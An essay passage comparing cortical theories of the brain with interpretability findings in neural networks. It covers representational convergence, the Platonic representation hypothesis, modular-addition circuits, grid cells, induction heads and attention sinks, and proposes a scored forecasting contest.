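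For example, suppose two units in one network compute a and b before the ReLU, and two units in another compute a + b and a − b. A linear map turns either pair into the other. The ReLU puts a bend in the first network's output where a or b crosses zero, and in the second network's output where a + b or a − b crosses zero. No linear map can move a bend, so the two networks can't stay weakly aligned at the next layer if that layer uses these units.

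The share of a layer's units that have a match is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number a solution can use. For example, if a task requires at least 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 of the 100 have a match.

A second theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at a late layer and are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit is redundant. In such networks, strong alignment almost always spreads back through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable".

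The argument depends heavily on networks being minimal, but Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether real networks and brains are, or whether learning avoids the rare exceptions to the theorem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) provides some evidence against minimality. It describes networks that develop far more redundancy than a task needs, because spare capacity helps them learn faster. The second theorem also assumes that the networks already agree at a late layer. This is reasonable for two classifiers trained on the same labels, but less so for a classifier and a visual cortex, which doesn't produce ImageNet labels.

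The experimental evidence is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar but their weights more different. They also point out that the layers of different vision networks tend to match in order. But Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its performance explained how many of its dimensions were universal, although contravariance suggests that better models should share more.

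In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison between models and brains, using 47 vision models and fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. For most brain regions, several very different models tied for the best alignment score. With a fitted linear map, the best models predicted one person's brain activity about as well as another person's brain did.

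The researchers then measured how strongly each region in one person's brain resembled every visual region in another person's. These patterns were consistent across people. No model reproduced them as well as another brain did, and the V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall alignment scores, reproduced them poorly for most regions. fMRI blurs neighbouring regions together, which may account for part of the pattern. Even so, Höfling and colleagues plausibly suggest that brains and models share a general-purpose representation suited to natural scenes but use it to solve tasks in different ways.

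### The same features in different networks

Interpretability researchers call their version of the convergence argument universality. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah says the same features and circuits form in networks with different architectures and training data. He finds the circuits more remarkable than the features because the networks learn the same weights between corresponding units. He also finds it tempting to think the same things form in humans, and cites early vision and the multimodal units in CLIP as examples.

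Later tests support a weaker claim. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of units had consistent counterparts in the other models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features in separately trained transformers do match, but only after the residual stream is rotated. We would expect this from Yamins and Nayebi's analysis, in which the residual stream aligns only weakly while the units inside each layer can align strongly.

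*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code. The same concepts had circuits in both models, but the layers that processed those concepts differed, as did the way the circuits built up across layers. Two models are too few to generalise from, but if the result holds more widely, it would count against theories of hierarchy, which are mainly about where and how a system processes things.

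### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader kind of convergence. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, even if some models learn from images and others from text.

To compare an image model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures paired with captions. For each picture they found the k most similar pictures according to the image model, and for its caption the k most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average of

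(number of neighbours in common) / k

They used 1,024 pairs and set k to 10, so unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in such comparisons. Some similarity measures give wider models higher scores by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. The researchers therefore shuffled the captions many times, took the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled each real score s:

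(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Gröger and colleagues set similarity scores below a threshold to zero and rescaled the rest. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.07. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

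Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even agreement on nearest neighbours shows much similarity between models. They repeated the comparison with up to 15 million image-caption pairs, and the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. Among millions, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two image models still agreed well in larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. Image and language models seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

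*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues compared neighbours locally but distances globally. The paper instead links all the items, for each model, into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share. More capable models shared more links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. The tree is still partly local, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total.

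There is good evidence that models of the same world share coarse categories. Yamins and Nayebi point out that contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns different tasks in the same world and predicts weaker agreement. The Platonic hypothesis better fits a comparison between a brain and an image classifier, because animals use vision to find food and avoid walls. But it is about what models represent, so it would not support a cortical theory's claims about the steps that produce a representation.

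### Two ways to add on a clock

A much simpler task provides the best-known challenge to universality. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, as on a clock face where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this. It placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles using trigonometric identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

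On a clock with twelve hours, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, that doesn't multiply the inputs. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

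The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but near the edge. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

The Pizza fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, whose midpoints are all at the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A network that added numbers modulo 59 was right 33 per cent of the time when only one circle was kept, and 91 per cent when three were kept. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it between the Clock and the Pizza, and that some networks used more complicated methods.

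Two later papers dispute that this is one task with several solutions. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed networks that included Zhong and colleagues' own. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, the activity entering the first ReLU formed a flat disc, as the midpoints do. They concluded that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. However, when a network received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, the activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

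*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers all of these networks. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only one candidate is in every set. Similarly, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

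Whether the networks share a solution therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. A more abstract description fits more systems, so a cortical theory gets less credit if it matches the networks only at that level. For example, "later stages combine the results of earlier ones" would fit nearly every network in these studies.

Defenders of contravariance can also reply that modular addition is too easy to narrow the possible solutions much. That may be right, but without an independent measure of difficulty, they could dismiss any counterexample this way. Yamins and Nayebi suggest using m, the number of units a task forces a layer to use, but they haven't measured it for real tasks.

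### The dispute over grid cells

In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to track their position from their speed and direction developed units resembling grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. This seemed to be a clear case of a task forcing networks into the same solution as the brain.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022 after training thousands of such networks. Nearly all the networks learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. These units usually appeared only when the researchers specified the desired output as simulated place cells, which respond to one location, with a particular kind of inhibition around it.

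Ben Sorscher and colleagues, including Yamins and Nayebi, replied that their mathematical theory had already explained which settings produce grids, and that many of the failures fell outside those settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that this confirmed their point, because the grids came from the chosen output, not from the need to track position.

Both sides accept that the details of the output matter, so tracking position is not enough to force a network to develop grid cells. Some of the extra conditions probably reflect real constraints on the brain. Sorscher's theory needs non-negative activity to get hexagonal grids, and firing rates can't be negative. The energy argument for single-purpose neurons relies on the same fact. But if a researcher adjusts the output until grid cells appear, the result isn't a prediction, because the researcher already knew that the brain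 has them.

### A learning algorithm and what it learns

The argument so far rests on the assumption that cortical theories and interpretability describe the same sort of thing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes a learning algorithm from what it learns. He imagines aliens dropping a trained image classifier on Earth. Most scientists catalogue its corner detectors and other parts, while a few work out that gradient descent on labelled pictures produced it. Both groups could be right, because they are answering different questions.

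Mountcastle's claim that all cortex performs the same basic operation could be about the learning algorithm. If so, a catalogue of features in a language model neither supports nor refutes it, because one learning algorithm can produce very different features. Gradient descent, for example, produced both edge detectors and dog-head detectors in vision models.

But a theory that doesn't predict what units represent gains no support when a unit happens to fit it. Someone who excuses the mismatches by saying that Hawkins described only a learning algorithm therefore can't cite CLIP's Spider-Man unit in his favour. Most of the theories also cover more than learning. Kurzweil describes what the recognisers recognise, from strokes up to ideas, and predictive coding describes what neurons signal while an animal perceives something, as well as how their connections change.

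A theory of learning can still make predictions about content if someone runs the algorithm. Jiang and Rao did this by training their model on natural videos and examining its receptive fields. A useful comparison would be to train the cortical algorithm and an ordinary network on the same data and check which features develop only in the cortical algorithm.

### Findings chosen without the brain in mind

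People who look for parallels with cortex will mostly remember the ones they find. A partial remedy is to start from major findings in interpretability and ask whether any theory of the brain described them first.

Induction heads let a transformer continue a pattern that has appeared once in its input. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, the model should predict "Lovelace". One attention head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a head in a later layer uses this record to find "Lovelace" and raises its probability. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, induction heads appear suddenly in training, when three gradually developing sub-circuits begin to work together.

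Hawkins came close to predicting the behaviour of induction heads. In his theory, part of a stored sequence calls up the rest. But in his theory the cortex stores sequences it has often received, whereas an induction head works after a single occurrence, without any change in the weights. He also didn't describe the induction head's two-step search. John Cleary and Ian Witten came at least as close without a theory of the brain. In 1984 they published a text-compression method that predicts the next character from what followed the same characters earlier.

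Two models of human memory associated with the hippocampus offer a closer parallel, though neither is a theory of cortical hierarchy. People who recall one word from a list tend to recall the next one soon afterwards. The first model, from 2009, explains this by having each recalled word bring back the context in which it appeared. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed in 2024 that induction heads behave in a similar way. They made this comparison after induction heads had been discovered, although the memory model is older than that discovery. At about the time induction heads were discovered, James Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer is closely related to the second model, an existing model of the hippocampus and its neighbouring cortex. Their result concerned the architecture and didn't predict induction heads.

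Trigonometric arithmetic has a good precedent in neuroscience. In 2008 Fiete and colleagues proposed that grid cells encode an animal's position as a set of remainders, because each group of grid cells repeats at its own spacing. The animal can update its position by shifting each group separately, without carrying digits. Their proposal resembles McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, but it concerns location, and nobody used it to predict how a network would add. Neuroscientists who study number usually describe neurons tuned to positions along a line, not around a circle. Mathematicians have long used sines and cosines to analyse quantities that wrap around.

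The third finding is that many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, even when it is irrelevant. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023. They found that language models that discarded the first few tokens broke down on long texts, but that keeping as few as four of those tokens restored their performance. The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. If the first of ten tokens scores 4 and the others score 0, the first gets 86 per cent of the weight. If that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

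No cortical theory predicted this. A standard model of V1 would even suggest the opposite, because it divides each neuron's input x by

σ + Σx

where the sum runs over neighbouring neurons and σ is a constant. The constant lets all the responses be small together, so there is no need for a sink. Adding a similar constant to softmax is one of the remedies that engineers have proposed.

None of the four cortical theories described any of these three mechanisms first, and they didn't predict high-low frequency detectors either. Three findings are too few to estimate a success rate, and transformers are probably the hardest case for theories of cortex. A list from image classifiers would favor the theories more, because it would include edge and curve detectors. But anyone who claims that the theories predict what interpretability finds has to count the findings from both transformers and image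 classifiers.

### How to run a fair forecast

A fair forecast would be made before the findings exist. Cortical theorists could take a network that nobody has yet examined in detail and publish which parts of it correspond to which parts of their theory, what they expect to find there, how to measure it and which result would count as a failure. They would have to choose the measure first because different reasonable measures can give different answers, as the audit of 17 language models found.

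Suppose the network has feedback connections and learns from video. A supporter of predictive coding might give a probability of 0.8 that at least one in twenty units in a named layer responds more strongly to a frame when it is unexpected than when it is expected, with repetition held equal. A rival who considers only the training data and the task might say 0.3. One common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the effect appears and 0 if it doesn't:

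| Forecaster | Probability | Penalty if it appears | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Task and data | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The cortical theory earns credit only if its total penalty over many such questions is lower than the rival's. Both could predict that a network has an oddball response or an edge detector, and those questions would then do little to distinguish between them.

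The researchers would also take every measurement in an untrained copy of the network to identify patterns that come from the architecture or the measurement method.

Finding the predicted units would not be enough, because the network might not use them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes showing that a part matters from showing what it does. Ablation is an imprecise way to find out what a part does, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

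The researchers could replace the feedback signal in the video network with one that predicts a different frame. If the units compute prediction errors, they should respond to the originally predicted frame and stop responding to the newly predicted one. If they only detect change in the input, replacing the feedback should make little difference.

The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring. If cortical theorists chose all the questions, the contest would favour topics on which cortex and networks are already known to agree. Some questions should come from a neutral source, such as a random sample of the network's features or whichever findings other researchers cite most over the next two years. A theorist who thinks the theory concerns only learning could decline some questions, but only before seeing the results.
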